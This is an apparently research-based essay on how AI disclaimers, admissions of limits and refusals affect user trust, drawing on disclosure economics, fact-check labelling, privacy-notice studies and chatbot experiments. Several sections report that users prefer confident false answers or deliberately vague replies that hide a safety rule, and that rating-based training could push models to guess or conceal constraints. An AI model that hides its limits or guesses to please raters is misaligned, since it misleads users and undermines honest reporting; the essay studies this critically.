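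In AI experiments, admitting limits has rarely raised trust in this way. Trust did not clearly change with the hedges that Kim and colleagues tested or the ChatGPT disclaimer that Spearing and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues' participants trusted an AI less even when they learned that it was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its stated confidence implied. In another experiment, people who saw a chatbot refuse some questions did not rate its other answers as more accurate.

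The second mechanism applies more directly to AI, because Dzindolet and colleagues' participants were already judging a machine. Ventura and colleagues' results are consistent with it, and in the classroom experiment with an AI tutor, students expected more help from the tutor after reading about its instructions. Developers could have a similar effect on users if they explain why language models invent facts but not how often.

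The third mechanism has two parts, moral licensing and strategic exaggeration. In moral licensing, a warning reduces an adviser's guilt about misleading people. Loewenstein and colleagues report that participants judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came before it. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. Some advisers instead showed restraint because they feared that people would ignore obviously inflated advice. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias as well as increase it, depending on whether people thought the setting called for putting clients or themselves first.

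The company that operates a chatbot may earn a commission even though the chatbot does not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's campaign chatbot had no information about which participants had learned its purpose, so it could not argue harder to make up for the influence it lost. A real campaign could add the disclosure and then test new system prompts until the chatbot regained that influence. That would be strategic exaggeration even if nobody at the company felt morally licensed to exaggerate. The experiment therefore shows what disclosure does when the adviser's behaviour stays the same, which it did not in the coin-jar study.

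Social pressure should be weaker with AI because most people use chatbots in private and can ignore an answer without making someone else lose a prize. People who knew the campaign chatbot's purpose were more willing to disagree with it. The pressure could return if a salesperson or doctor presents the AI's advice in person.

### A disclaimer read as self-awareness

The most direct example of users reading an AI disclaimer as a good sign comes from a small survey in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026). Some respondents took disclaimers to mean that a system was honest or aware of its own limits, and one said that this increased their confidence in the information.

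Todkar, a high-school student in California, surveyed 52 people, most of them highly educated. Each rated about ten short passages on finance, medicine or AI, for a total of 378 ratings. Some passages had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5.

The survey is very weak evidence that disclaimers increase trust. Todkar does not compare trust in passages with and without a disclaimer, so the claim rests on written comments. The passages in the AI group contained general information about AI systems, and respondents did not use a chatbot or make any decisions. Trust differed significantly between subject areas, with medicine rated highest, but where the disclaimer was placed did not significantly affect how much people said it influenced them.

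That last measure is also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as people who saw a banner (3.26). Many respondents must have been answering some other question or choosing the middle of the scale. The comments show that at least one person found a disclaimer reassuring. That effect is worth testing in a larger experiment that measures reliance.

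### When candour should raise trust

It is sometimes reasonable to trust a candid source more. An admission is evidence of reliability if reliable sources are more likely to make it than unreliable ones:

odds of reliability after the admission = odds before × (share of reliable sources that admit ÷ share of unreliable sources that admit)

Suppose half of all AI developers are reliable. If 90% of the reliable ones and 90% of the unreliable ones post a disclaimer, the chance that a developer who posts one is reliable is still 50%. If only 30% of the unreliable ones post it, the chance rises to 75%. "This system can make mistakes" belongs to the first case, since any company can post it with almost nothing to lose.

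An admission is more informative when faking it would harm whoever makes it. A developer that names the tasks its system does badly may send customers to a competitor for those tasks, and if it publishes an error rate, it risks embarrassment should outsiders measure a higher one. Mercer's managers were in a similar position, because investors dislike forecasts of poor earnings and later see the actual results.

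Individuals have difficulty checking advice for bias. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave less weight to advice from someone with a conflict of interest when they also received advice from someone without one, but only when the conflicted advice was clearly biased, both advisers' interests were disclosed, and the two pieces of advice arrived together. Penalties for biased advisers and many rounds of feedback have also helped in laboratories, but Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that these remedies are practical where bias is hard to detect. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

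Competition may help keep advisers honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect, and they suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition only works this way if clients eventually find out who gave good advice. That is easier to check with AI, because outsiders can ask several chatbots the same thousand questions and compare the answers with the developers' claims, which nobody can do with a thousand private consultations.

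Even a truthful admission justifies extra trust only in some things. If a developer accurately reports that its AI system is weak at arithmetic, users have reason to believe the developer's other reports, but not to think the system is better at law. Admitting doubt about individual answers, however, can justify more trust in the others. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and hedges on 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones. Of the 80 answers without a hedge, 72 are right, so users should trust those answers at 90% rather than 80%. If the system instead hedged on 20 answers at random, about 80% of the unhedged answers would be right, and any extra trust in them would be misplaced.

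## What do people conclude about risks that nobody mentions?

Suppose two AI systems each get 20 of 100 questions about medicines wrong. The first system's developer publishes the error rate and the second's publishes nothing, so a user comparing the systems must guess the second one's rate. Someone who suspects a cover-up will guess more than 20%. Someone who assumes the second system is typical will guess the rate they expect of a typical system, perhaps 10%. Someone who never thinks about errors will in effect guess zero. Publishing the rate therefore helps the first developer with the user who suspects a cover-up and hurts it with the other two.

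In the standard economic theory of disclosure, buyers are all like the first user, and their suspicion makes silence pointless.

### Why silence should not pay

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Imagine ten sellers whose products have qualities from 1 to 10. Buyers pay whatever they believe a product is worth. A seller can prove its quality or say nothing, but it can't lie.

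1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 5.5. Sellers 6 to 10 are worth more than that, so they disclose.
2. Buyers realise that the silent sellers must be 1 to 5 and pay them only 3. Sellers 4 and 5 now do better by disclosing.
3. That leaves sellers 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so seller 3 discloses.
4. Silence now means seller 1 or 2, and buyers pay 1.5. Seller 2 discloses, and only seller 1 is left.

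Economists call this unraveling. Seller 1 gains nothing by staying silent, because buyers know exactly what its silence means. If real markets worked this way, disclosure laws would be almost unnecessary.

The argument needs strong assumptions. Disclosure must be free, and buyers must be able to verify it. Buyers must also know that sellers know the quality of what they sell, agree on what counts as quality, notice when a seller is silent, and follow the reasoning to the end.

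Most of these hold less well for AI products. Developers have to pay for tests and may not know about a weakness that nobody has looked for, so a silent developer may be unaware of a problem rather than hiding it. Developers can also advertise the benchmarks on which their systems do well and say little about limitations or safety risks, as Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI*, an experiment with a simulated market for AI systems. A buyer who sees a page of favourable scores may not notice that anything is missing.

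Sellers may stay silent because disclosure is expensive, even when buyers aren't fooled. Suppose sellers 1 to 5 have products worth 1 to 5, disclosure costs each seller 2, and all buyers reason fully. If sellers 1 to 4 stay silent, buyers pay each of them 2.5, the average value of their products. Seller 4 is better off silent because it would keep only 2 after disclosing, while seller 5 is better off disclosing because it would keep 3. To find out whether silence misleads people, researchers therefore have to compare what buyers believe about the products of silent sellers with how good those products are.

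### When some buyers think silence means nothing

Now make disclosure free again, but suppose that 60% of buyers take silence to mean average quality, 5.5. The other 40% reason correctly about who stays silent, and the price reflects the mean belief of all buyers. Sellers 1 to 4 then stay silent, and their products sell for

0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 4.3

Sellers 1 to 4 stay silent, and their average quality is only 2.5. Seller 4 would get 4 by disclosing, which is 0.3 less than the 4.3 it gets by staying silent. Seller 5 discloses because that gets it 5, while silence would get it 4.3, or 4.5 once the careful buyers allowed for its presence among the silent sellers. The unraveling therefore stops at seller 5.

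The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of trusting buyers.

| Buyers who take silence as average | Silent sellers | Price of a silent product | Average quality of silent products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 1 to 3 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1 to 4 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 1 to 5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

Even if every buyer is trusting, the better half of the sellers disclose, because buyers would otherwise assume their products are only average. The worst sellers gain most from silence. When 60% of buyers are trusting, seller 1 gets 3.3 more than its product is worth, while seller 4 gets only 0.3 more.

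If seller 4 disclosed out of principle, it would get 4, slightly less than the 4.1 that each of the three silent sellers would get for a worse product.

### Too little suspicion

In laboratory games, people behave more like the trusting buyers than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders withheld information.

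Senders had good reason to withhold information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. Receivers seem to have misjudged the withheld information, rather than recognized it as bad news and failed to act on it, because their actions matched their stated beliefs about it.

The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback, so people may be able to learn how to interpret silence by repeatedly seeing what had been withheld. Few chatbot users get this feedback, because a user who never discovers an error can't connect it with something the developer left out.

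### Films that critics never saw

The film industry offers a test outside the laboratory. Studios normally show a film to critics before its release, which is a cheap and credible way to disclose its quality, but sometimes they don't. Audiences who reasoned fully would infer that a film withheld from critics is bad, so withholding it would not raise its box-office revenue.

*To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) examined 1,303 films that opened widely in the United States. Films withheld from critics earned 10% to 30% more at the domestic box office, after adjusting for quality and other differences. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) compared withheld films with reviewed films that were similarly likely to have been withheld, and estimated the premium at 35% to 55%.

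The withheld films were mostly poor. Critics gave them an average score of 30 out of 100, and none reached 67. Audiences also seem to have been disappointed. They rated withheld films about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than reviewed films of comparable quality, as one would expect if some viewers would have skipped the film had they read a review. The premium was smaller abroad, particularly in Mexico, where films usually opened after American reviews had come out.

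Brown and colleagues explained the pattern with a model in which people stop reasoning after different numbers of steps. Suppose film quality runs evenly from 0 to 100. Someone who takes no steps assumes a withheld film is average and expects 50. Someone who takes one step realises that studios would withhold films below 50, and so expects 25. This model fitted the data better than one in which everybody reasons to the end, and the moviegoers in it took about as many steps as people do in laboratory games.

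Studios chose which films to withhold, so the premium may have another cause. A studio might be more likely to hide a bad film from critics if it had a brilliant trailer, which could also help the film do well. Brown and colleagues looked for signs of this and found the opposite, since withheld films with unusually large marketing budgets did worse. But they could not rule out every hidden difference between the films, and they say they have no evidence of a causal link.

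The timing is also hard to explain by audience gullibility alone. Studios withheld about 6% of films in 2000–2005 and about 18% in 2006–2009, and the premium was statistically significant only in the later period. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios at first expected audiences to be more suspicious than they were, then noticed that withheld films did well and withheld more. If they are right, studios learned to take advantage of withholding faster than audiences learned to be suspicious of it.

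Many moviegoers probably didn't know whether critics had seen a film, so box-office takings can't show how many people noticed the silence and drew the wrong conclusion, and how many never noticed. The difference matters for an AI developer's customers because feedback could correct a wrong inference, but customers who don't know that anything is missing haven't made one.

### The headlines without a warning

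People can also draw conclusions from a missing warning when they have seen warnings elsewhere. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this with political headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). Fact-checkers can't examine every story, so a headline without a warning may be one they checked and found true, or one they never looked at. A reader who allows for the first possibility will trust that headline more than if no headlines carried warnings.

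Some of this extra trust is justified. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, half of them true. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. Of the 18 headlines without a warning, 12 (67%) were true, compared with 50% of the headlines shown to the group that saw no warnings. A reader who knew this would be right to trust unlabelled headlines more as a group, but would also become more likely to believe the six false ones among them. Pennycook and colleagues proved that readers who update their beliefs by the rules of probability will always show this effect, however often they think fact-checkers examine stories or make mistakes.

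In the experiment, warnings on some false headlines had a real but tiny effect on how people judged headlines without them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the perceived accuracy of unlabelled headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The perceived accuracy of labelled false headlines fell from 0.220 to 0.187. When the researchers asked some of the group that saw warnings what a missing warning meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

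A second experiment, with 1,568 social media users who were willing to share political content, put the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. It also added a group that saw "TRUE" on most of the true headlines. The table shows how often people said they would consider sharing each kind of headline.

| Headline | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, labelled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
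| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | No implied truth effect |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | No implied truth effect |
| True, labelled | – | – | 46.0% |

The "TRUE" labels removed the implied truth effect and slightly reversed it. Once people could see which headlines had passed a check, they no longer had a reason to think an unlabelled one had passed too.

The "FALSE" labels still did more good than harm. They covered three quarters of the false headlines, so people's average willingness to share a false headline fell from 29.8% to about 21%. If the effects on labelled and unlabelled headlines stayed the same size, labelling fewer than about a third of the false headlines would increase the sharing of false news. But the increase in sharing of unlabelled headlines would probably shrink, because a missing label would be weaker evidence that a headline is true. If half of all headlines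 are false and fact-checkers label only one false headline in ten, an unlabelled headline is about 53% likely to be true, compared with 50% without any labels.

A developer's list of known weaknesses could have a similar effect. If a chatbot's list includes only arithmetic and legal citations, users may assume that the developer tested medicine and found no problem, even if the developer never tested it. Also listing what was tested and found reliable might help, as the "TRUE" labels did, because users could then see what remains untested. However, Pennycook and colleagues studied headlines, so applying their result to chatbots is an extrapolation.

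Kim and colleagues' experiment with hedged medical answers gives a rough check on the worry that missing hedges reassure people, and the results don't support it. If the worry were right, people who saw hedges on some answers should have done worse on the unhedged wrong answers than people who saw no hedges at all. Those who saw hedges did about as well when the hedges were impersonal and better when they were in the first person. But nobody had told them that the AI would flag its doubts, whereas Pennycook and colleagues explained the "FALSE" label before showing it.

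### Raising a subject that people had not considered

People who see a label on one headline and none on the next have started to think about accuracy. But many customers never think about a risk that nobody mentions, and a company that brings it up may make them start worrying about it.

Brough, Norton and colleagues (2022), in *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, studied this question using privacy notices, which tell customers how a company will handle their personal data. Formal notices lowered trust and interest in buying, even when they stressed protection or left out any practice that might alarm people. Most managers they surveyed had expected a notice to make customers feel more secure. The title compares a notice to bulletproof glass, which protects visitors but also makes them wonder why a building needs it.

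Today in Digital's *The Uncomfortable Truth About Privacy Consent Banners*, an interview with Aaron Brough, describes a test with real customers of Borrowell, a Canadian financial company. To join, people had to complete nine steps, which included giving details such as their income and allowing access to a credit report. For seven days, the researchers randomly varied the first screen. Some visitors saw only a link to the privacy policy, while others first read an explanation of the company's commitment to protecting their information. Both groups faced the same data practices and could open the policy, but significantly fewer people enrolled after reading the explanation.

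Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues (2017), in *Now that you mention it*, found something similar in a survey experiment. People gave away less of their sensitive information when the researchers had mentioned online privacy than when they had not, even if what people read about companies' practices was favourable. Mentioning the subject seems to have reminded people of a concern they already had.

In Brough and colleagues' experiments, the penalty disappeared when customers already had a reason to distrust the company, presumably because the notice then addressed that worry. It also disappeared when the notice included a caring phrase, such as "We care about protecting your privacy." *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (Beck and Sanwal, 2023), a published exchange with the researchers, reports that people were more interested in buying after a notice with such a phrase than when there was no notice.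 The phrase commits a company to nothing, so a company can also use it to gain trust it doesn't deserve.

A developer shouldn't count on a caring sentence in an AI disclosure to cancel the penalty. Brough gives "We're committed to the protection of your information" as an example of caring language, yet the text that put off Borrowell's customers also explained the company's commitment to protecting them.

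A privacy notice also differs from an admission that a product is faulty, because it describes protection and makes customers warier by reminding them of the danger. A published error rate gives people a more direct reason to be wary, and sometimes a good one. The privacy experiments therefore can't show how much of the drop in trust would be mistaken when a developer discloses an AI system's limits. They do show that people can trust a company less for mentioning a risk, even when its practices are no worse than those of a company that doesn't mention it.

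### When people notice that something is missing

Brough told Today in Digital that a missing privacy notice "doesn't usually send up red flags", although it should, because the company has promised nothing. But in their last experiment, Brough and colleagues found that people were less interested in buying when privacy information was conspicuously absent, just as they were when it was present.

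Apple's App Store offers an everyday example of how missing information can be made visible. In Ohio State's *Online privacy notices*, David Norton, another of the researchers, mentions the store's privacy labels, which can state that an app's developer has not provided details of how it handles data. A customer who would never have looked for a privacy policy can then see that one developer has provided these details and another has not.

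Comparing options may have the same effect. Eponymous Pickle's *The Effect of Privacy Notices* (2020), a blog post that reproduces the summary of an earlier version of the research, reports a weaker penalty when people judged options side by side. Perhaps seeing one company's notice makes it more obvious that another has none. This result is weak support for predictions about AI because the summary of the final paper doesn't list it.

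### A candid AI system beside a silent one

Someone who uses only a system that doesn't disclose its risks will probably not ask what its developer left out. Privacy research supports this for data practices, but applying it to AI errors is an extrapolation. It is doubtful for ordinary mistakes, because most people have already heard that chatbots get things wrong. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the people who received no error figure slightly overestimated the AI's error rate. People are more likely to overlook limits they have no experience of, such as a commission on the products a chatbot recommends or a weakness in one branch of medicine.

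If users do notice that a developer has published nothing, the laboratory games and the film takings suggest that many will assume its system is about average. Nobody in those studies was judging an AI system, so this too is an extrapolation. If it holds, users will compare the risk that a candid developer admits with the risk they consider average. The candid and silent systems both get 20 of 100 questions about medicines wrong. Users who think that typical systems get 10 wrong will prefer the silent one, while those who think that typical systems get 30 wrong will prefer the candid one. A developer can therefore be honest without losing customers if its system is better than people expect. If its system is worse, it may lose customers to a silent rival that is worse still, as seller 4 did.

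Users who see both systems together may be harder to fool. They learn from the candid developer's figure that error rates exist and that developers can measure them, which gives them a reason to ask the other developer for its own. They would probably ask more readily if a comparison table listed the second company's figure as "not disclosed" than if its website had no page about error rates. This prediction rests on the privacy experiments, which measured whether people wanted to buy a product, not how accurate they believed it was. The effect may also depend on how common disclosure becomes. Brough and his colleagues told Beck and Sanwal that people would probably pay less attention to privacy notices as the notices became more familiar, but that a missing notice could stand out more as more companies had to provide one.

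## Do users prefer a chatbot that hides its limits?

A developer may lose customers by describing its system's limits, and a chatbot can disappoint users by revealing them in conversation. When it lacks an answer or has a rule against giving it, it can refuse openly or hide the limit behind a guess or a vague reply. In experiments, users have mostly preferred replies that hide the limit, but they rated the replies without knowing that anything was hidden.

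### A false answer or no answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues compared correct answers, false answers and refusals. In February 2026, they showed each of 599 American adults 18 everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Participants believed that a chatbot was answering live, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of late 2025, had written the replies in advance. The false answers were plausible alterations of correct ones, such as the claim that lawyers could "sometimes bend the truth" to protect their clients.

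One group saw no refusals. The other four saw either two or four, worded "I'm unable to answer that question" or nearly the same. In two of these groups, the refusals gave a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. In every group, half of the remaining replies were correct and half were false. The table shows average satisfaction on a five-point scale.

| Group | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals |
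|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw refusals, people were significantly more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Giving a reason raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when there were two refusals, but by only 0.18 when there were four, an increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The chatbot had only two reasons, so people who saw four refusals read each reason twice. They may have tired of the repeated wording rather than of the refusals.

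An earlier study, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), also found that giving reasons helps. It tested several styles of refusal on about 105 people. According to Nahar and colleagues' summary, people found brief refusals without a justification more frustrating, and less useful and appropriate, than more informative ones. But even the best-liked refusals in the 2026 experiment scored more than a point below false answers.

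Nahar and colleagues stress that people preferred the false answers despite recognising that they were less accurate. Participants rated the false answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.9 for correct ones. But 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, so many people must have thought the false answers were at least partly true. People can quite reasonably prefer an answer that might be right over no answer. The averages don't show whether people who were sure an answer was false still preferred it to a refusal.

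### Refusals and the rest of the conversation

Nahar and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot's answers as equally accurate, and thought the chatbot equally confident in them, whether or not it had refused other questions. They found no sign that refusing some questions made its other answers more credible, as it could if users inferred that the chatbot answers only when it has good grounds.

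Participants in this experiment had no reason to trust the other answers more, because the refusals, like randomly placed hedges, were unrelated to which answers were false. They also received no feedback that would let them learn whether a refusal meant anything.

Although people disliked being refused an answer, refusals did little damage to their opinion of the chatbot as a whole. After the last question, participants rated it on 13 items, including how trustworthy, reliable and useful it was and whether they intended to use it. The chatbot that never refused scored only 0.09 points higher than the others on a five-point scale, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.10 points lower to 0.28 points higher.

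The exception was people with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a strong desire for definite answers and a dislike of uncertainty. They rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need for closure. The people who most like a chatbot that always answers may therefore also be misled by it most often.

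### The appeal of a vague reply

Chatbots can also refuse because of a rule, even when they could answer the question. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to rate replies to questions that a safety rule might cover. Each participant used four simulated chatbots and rated two replies from each, giving 3,840 ratings.

The questions sounded neutral, but each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. Someone asking how companies prevent network intrusions, for example, might be an IT specialist protecting a network or a hacker trying to get into one. GPT-4o had written five types of reply to each question:

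- full compliance, which answers the question completely;
- partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out anything specific enough to act on;
- redirection, which declines but offers related information;
- a refusal with an explanation;
- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that."

Each person saw four full answers and one reply of each of the other four types. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales, calculated from the differences Zheng and colleagues report.

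| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.28 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.24 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

People liked full answers best, whatever motive they had adopted. Partial compliance came second on every measure. It raised frustration by 1.11 points compared with a full answer, less than half the 2.85-point increase from a direct refusal. Participants also considered partial compliance more ethically appropriate than any of the open refusals.

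Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance to keep users both safe and satisfied. But it hides the rule by design. In one sample reply, the user learns only that a process involves several chemical reactions and that the outcome depends on many factors, not that a rule kept the chatbot from giving details.

Participants rated how transparent the chatbot seemed about what it chose to disclose. Partial compliance, which was designed to hide the constraint, scored higher than any of the open refusals. Its lead over the explained refusal, which stated the constraint and explained it, was only 0.16 points and may be due to chance. A developer can't use these ratings to determine whether its chatbot is actually being open with users.

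Participants did notice that the vague replies fell short of full answers, rating them 1.3 points lower for compliance. They rated direct refusals 4.2 points lower than full answers.

It is unclear, however, how much of partial compliance's appeal came from hiding the rule. Unlike a direct refusal, partial compliance both hides the rule and gives some information on the subject. A chatbot could give the same general information and add that it had left out the details. Of the replies tested, redirection is the closest to this, but it offers information on a related topic instead of a general answer to the question. Zheng and colleagues' results therefore don't show that a chatbot has to hide its rules to be popular.

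Many of the questions were also too innocent to justify a refusal, including "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" A chatbot that wouldn't discuss a balanced diet would annoy even someone who supports safety rules, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much people dislike refusals of dangerous requests.

### Votes and abandoned conversations

Refusals also seem to be unpopular when people ask their own questions. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter a question, see replies from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a program to classify the rest. The program was 88% accurate on a test sample.

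Ordinary replies won 36% of their contests. Technical refusals, in which the model lacked an ability or some information, won 16%. Ethical refusals, in which the model cited a concern such as safety or the law, won 8%, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary reply. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals can seem moralising and judgmental. They did better when the request was clearly sensitive, as with illegal content, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request.

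The voting format probably makes refusals look worse than they would in normal use, because voters also see the other model's answer, while most chatbot users see only the refusal. Both models receive the same question, but they may differ in quality as well as in willingness to answer, and Pasch did not adjust for quality.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, dealt with both problems by using logs of ordinary conversations with 15 models. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, the same model may refuse one user's request and grant a nearly identical request from another. Kireyev compared how often the two users in such pairs sent another message. In seven of the 13 reasonably precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect.

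Simpler comparisons can greatly exaggerate the effect of a refusal. Users of a small model called Koala who had been refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than those who hadn't, but the gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar requests. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. Continuing is also an imperfect sign of satisfaction. In one set of conversations, 78% of the messages that users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the original request.

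These users knew that other chatbots existed, and some may have taken their requests to one. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimates from Arena votes that strict refusal policies at companies with proprietary models help weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. None of these analyses separates false or deliberately vague replies from good ones, so they measure how much a chatbot loses by refusing, but not how much it would gain by hiding its limits.

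### What the training programs preferred

Users' preferences can affect how chatbots behave, because developers train models partly on human ratings of their replies. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance also encourage guessing.

Many developers also use reward models, programs that score replies during training. Zheng and colleagues examined five of these, along with GPT-4o as a judge. Apart from full answers, they often ranked partial compliance lowest, and several ranked direct refusals highest when the user's motive was malicious. But on a second set of openly harmful requests, two of them ranked full compliance first regardless of motive.

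Other automated judges have shown a similar tendency. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did, but did not do the same for technical refusals.

Zheng and colleagues treat the gap between reward models and users as a fault in the reward models. But the gap may help users who need to know that a rule applies, because training with reward models that score vague replies poorly makes a chatbot less likely to hide its rules. The reward models may have given vague replies low scores for being poor answers rather than for hiding rules, and an honest but incomplete answer might have scored just as low.

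The nine chatbots that Zheng and colleagues tested also used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal. Those chatbots and reward models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

### What the ratings leave out

Refusals had only a small effect on overall ratings in Nahar and colleagues' study, which shows that satisfaction with a reply is a poor guide to whether someone trusts the chatbot. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study were less willing to reuse a chatbot that refused, but they answered that question immediately after a single reply. Neither study measured whether people relied on the chatbot appropriately. A refusal at least avoids giving the user a convincing false answer, which would encourage over-reliance.

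The participants also had nothing to lose from a false answer. One of Nahar and colleagues' questions was how to keep someone from choking during a seizure. A false answer could endanger someone who followed it, but participants only had to rate it and received the same $2.94 whatever they believed. People in a real emergency would care more about accuracy, though they might also find a refusal even more frustrating.

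Participants also did not know what had been hidden when they gave their ratings. Nahar and colleagues waited until after the last questionnaire to reveal that some answers were false. Zheng and colleagues collected each rating immediately after the reply, when participants had no way of knowing that the vague replies were deliberately vague.

Suppose users did discover every false answer and rated it 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score, while still rating correct answers 3.77 and explained refusals 1.91. Guesses with probability *p* of being right would then average 1 + 2.77*p*, so guessing would still earn better ratings than refusing if *p* were above about 0.33. Part of the problem is the scale, on which an error that puts someone in hospital can't score lower than a trivial one. Discovering the errors might also change the other ratings, for example by making people more grateful for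 refusals.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's persuasion experiment, people thought less of a campaign when they learned that its chatbot had hidden instructions, so users may also react badly to discovering that a chatbot has hidden its limits. But the chatbot in the experiment was trying to change people's opinions. Users may be more forgiving when a chatbot hides a safety rule, particularly if they agree with the rule.

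### Testing whether the preference survives discovery

An experiment could test this by having each participant use two chatbots for tasks with a cash bonus for correct work. Both would run on the same model and follow the same rule against giving details on a quarter of the questions. On those questions, one chatbot would give a vague reply, and the other would give the same reply plus a sentence explaining that a rule had prevented it from saying more. Any difference in popularity would then be due to the admission.

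After using both chatbots, half the participants, chosen at random, would learn which of the first chatbot's replies were deliberately vague and what they left out. The other half would read something unrelated. Everyone would then choose one of the chatbots for another paid round. If the informed half chose the first chatbot as often as the other half did, learning what it withheld would not have changed their preference. With about 390 people in each half, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share choosing the first chatbot. A second version could compare a chatbot that guesses with one that says when it doesn't know, and show half the participants which guesses were wrong.

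Concealment might still be profitable even if far fewer users chose the vague chatbot once they knew it was hiding its limits. If 70% of unaware users and 30% of informed users chose it, it would attract a majority until half of all users had found out.

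## Do buyers punish candid sellers?

The low ratings that refusals receive don't show how many customers a candid company would lose. Experiments in which people buy something, or earn money from their choices, are better evidence.

Research on candid sellers covers three admissions: that the customer is dealing with an AI, that a person used AI to do the work, and that the product has faults. Admitting a fault tells buyers something about what they would get. The other two admissions may tell them little about that, but the biggest reported losses follow those two.

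### Sales calls from a machine

The best-known figure comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received a highly structured sales call about renewing a loan. The researchers randomly varied whether the caller was a proficient worker, an inexperienced worker or a voice chatbot, and whether and when the chatbot identified itself as one.

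Chatbots that didn't identify themselves as chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they did so before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. So for every 100 sales by an undisclosed chatbot, a disclosed one made about 20 and an inexperienced worker about 25.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to a prejudice against machines, arguing that the chatbots were objectively competent. But their evidence of competence is that the chatbots sold a lot of loans, and a chatbot can do that without serving borrowers well. We can't tell from sales figures whether the customers who declined needed the loan, and so whether declining was a mistake.

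The penalty was smaller when the chatbot identified itself later and among customers who had used AI before. Late disclosure helps the seller partly because the customer has less chance to act on it. Because experience with AI reduced the penalty, it may have shrunk since 2019, when few people had held a long conversation with a machine.

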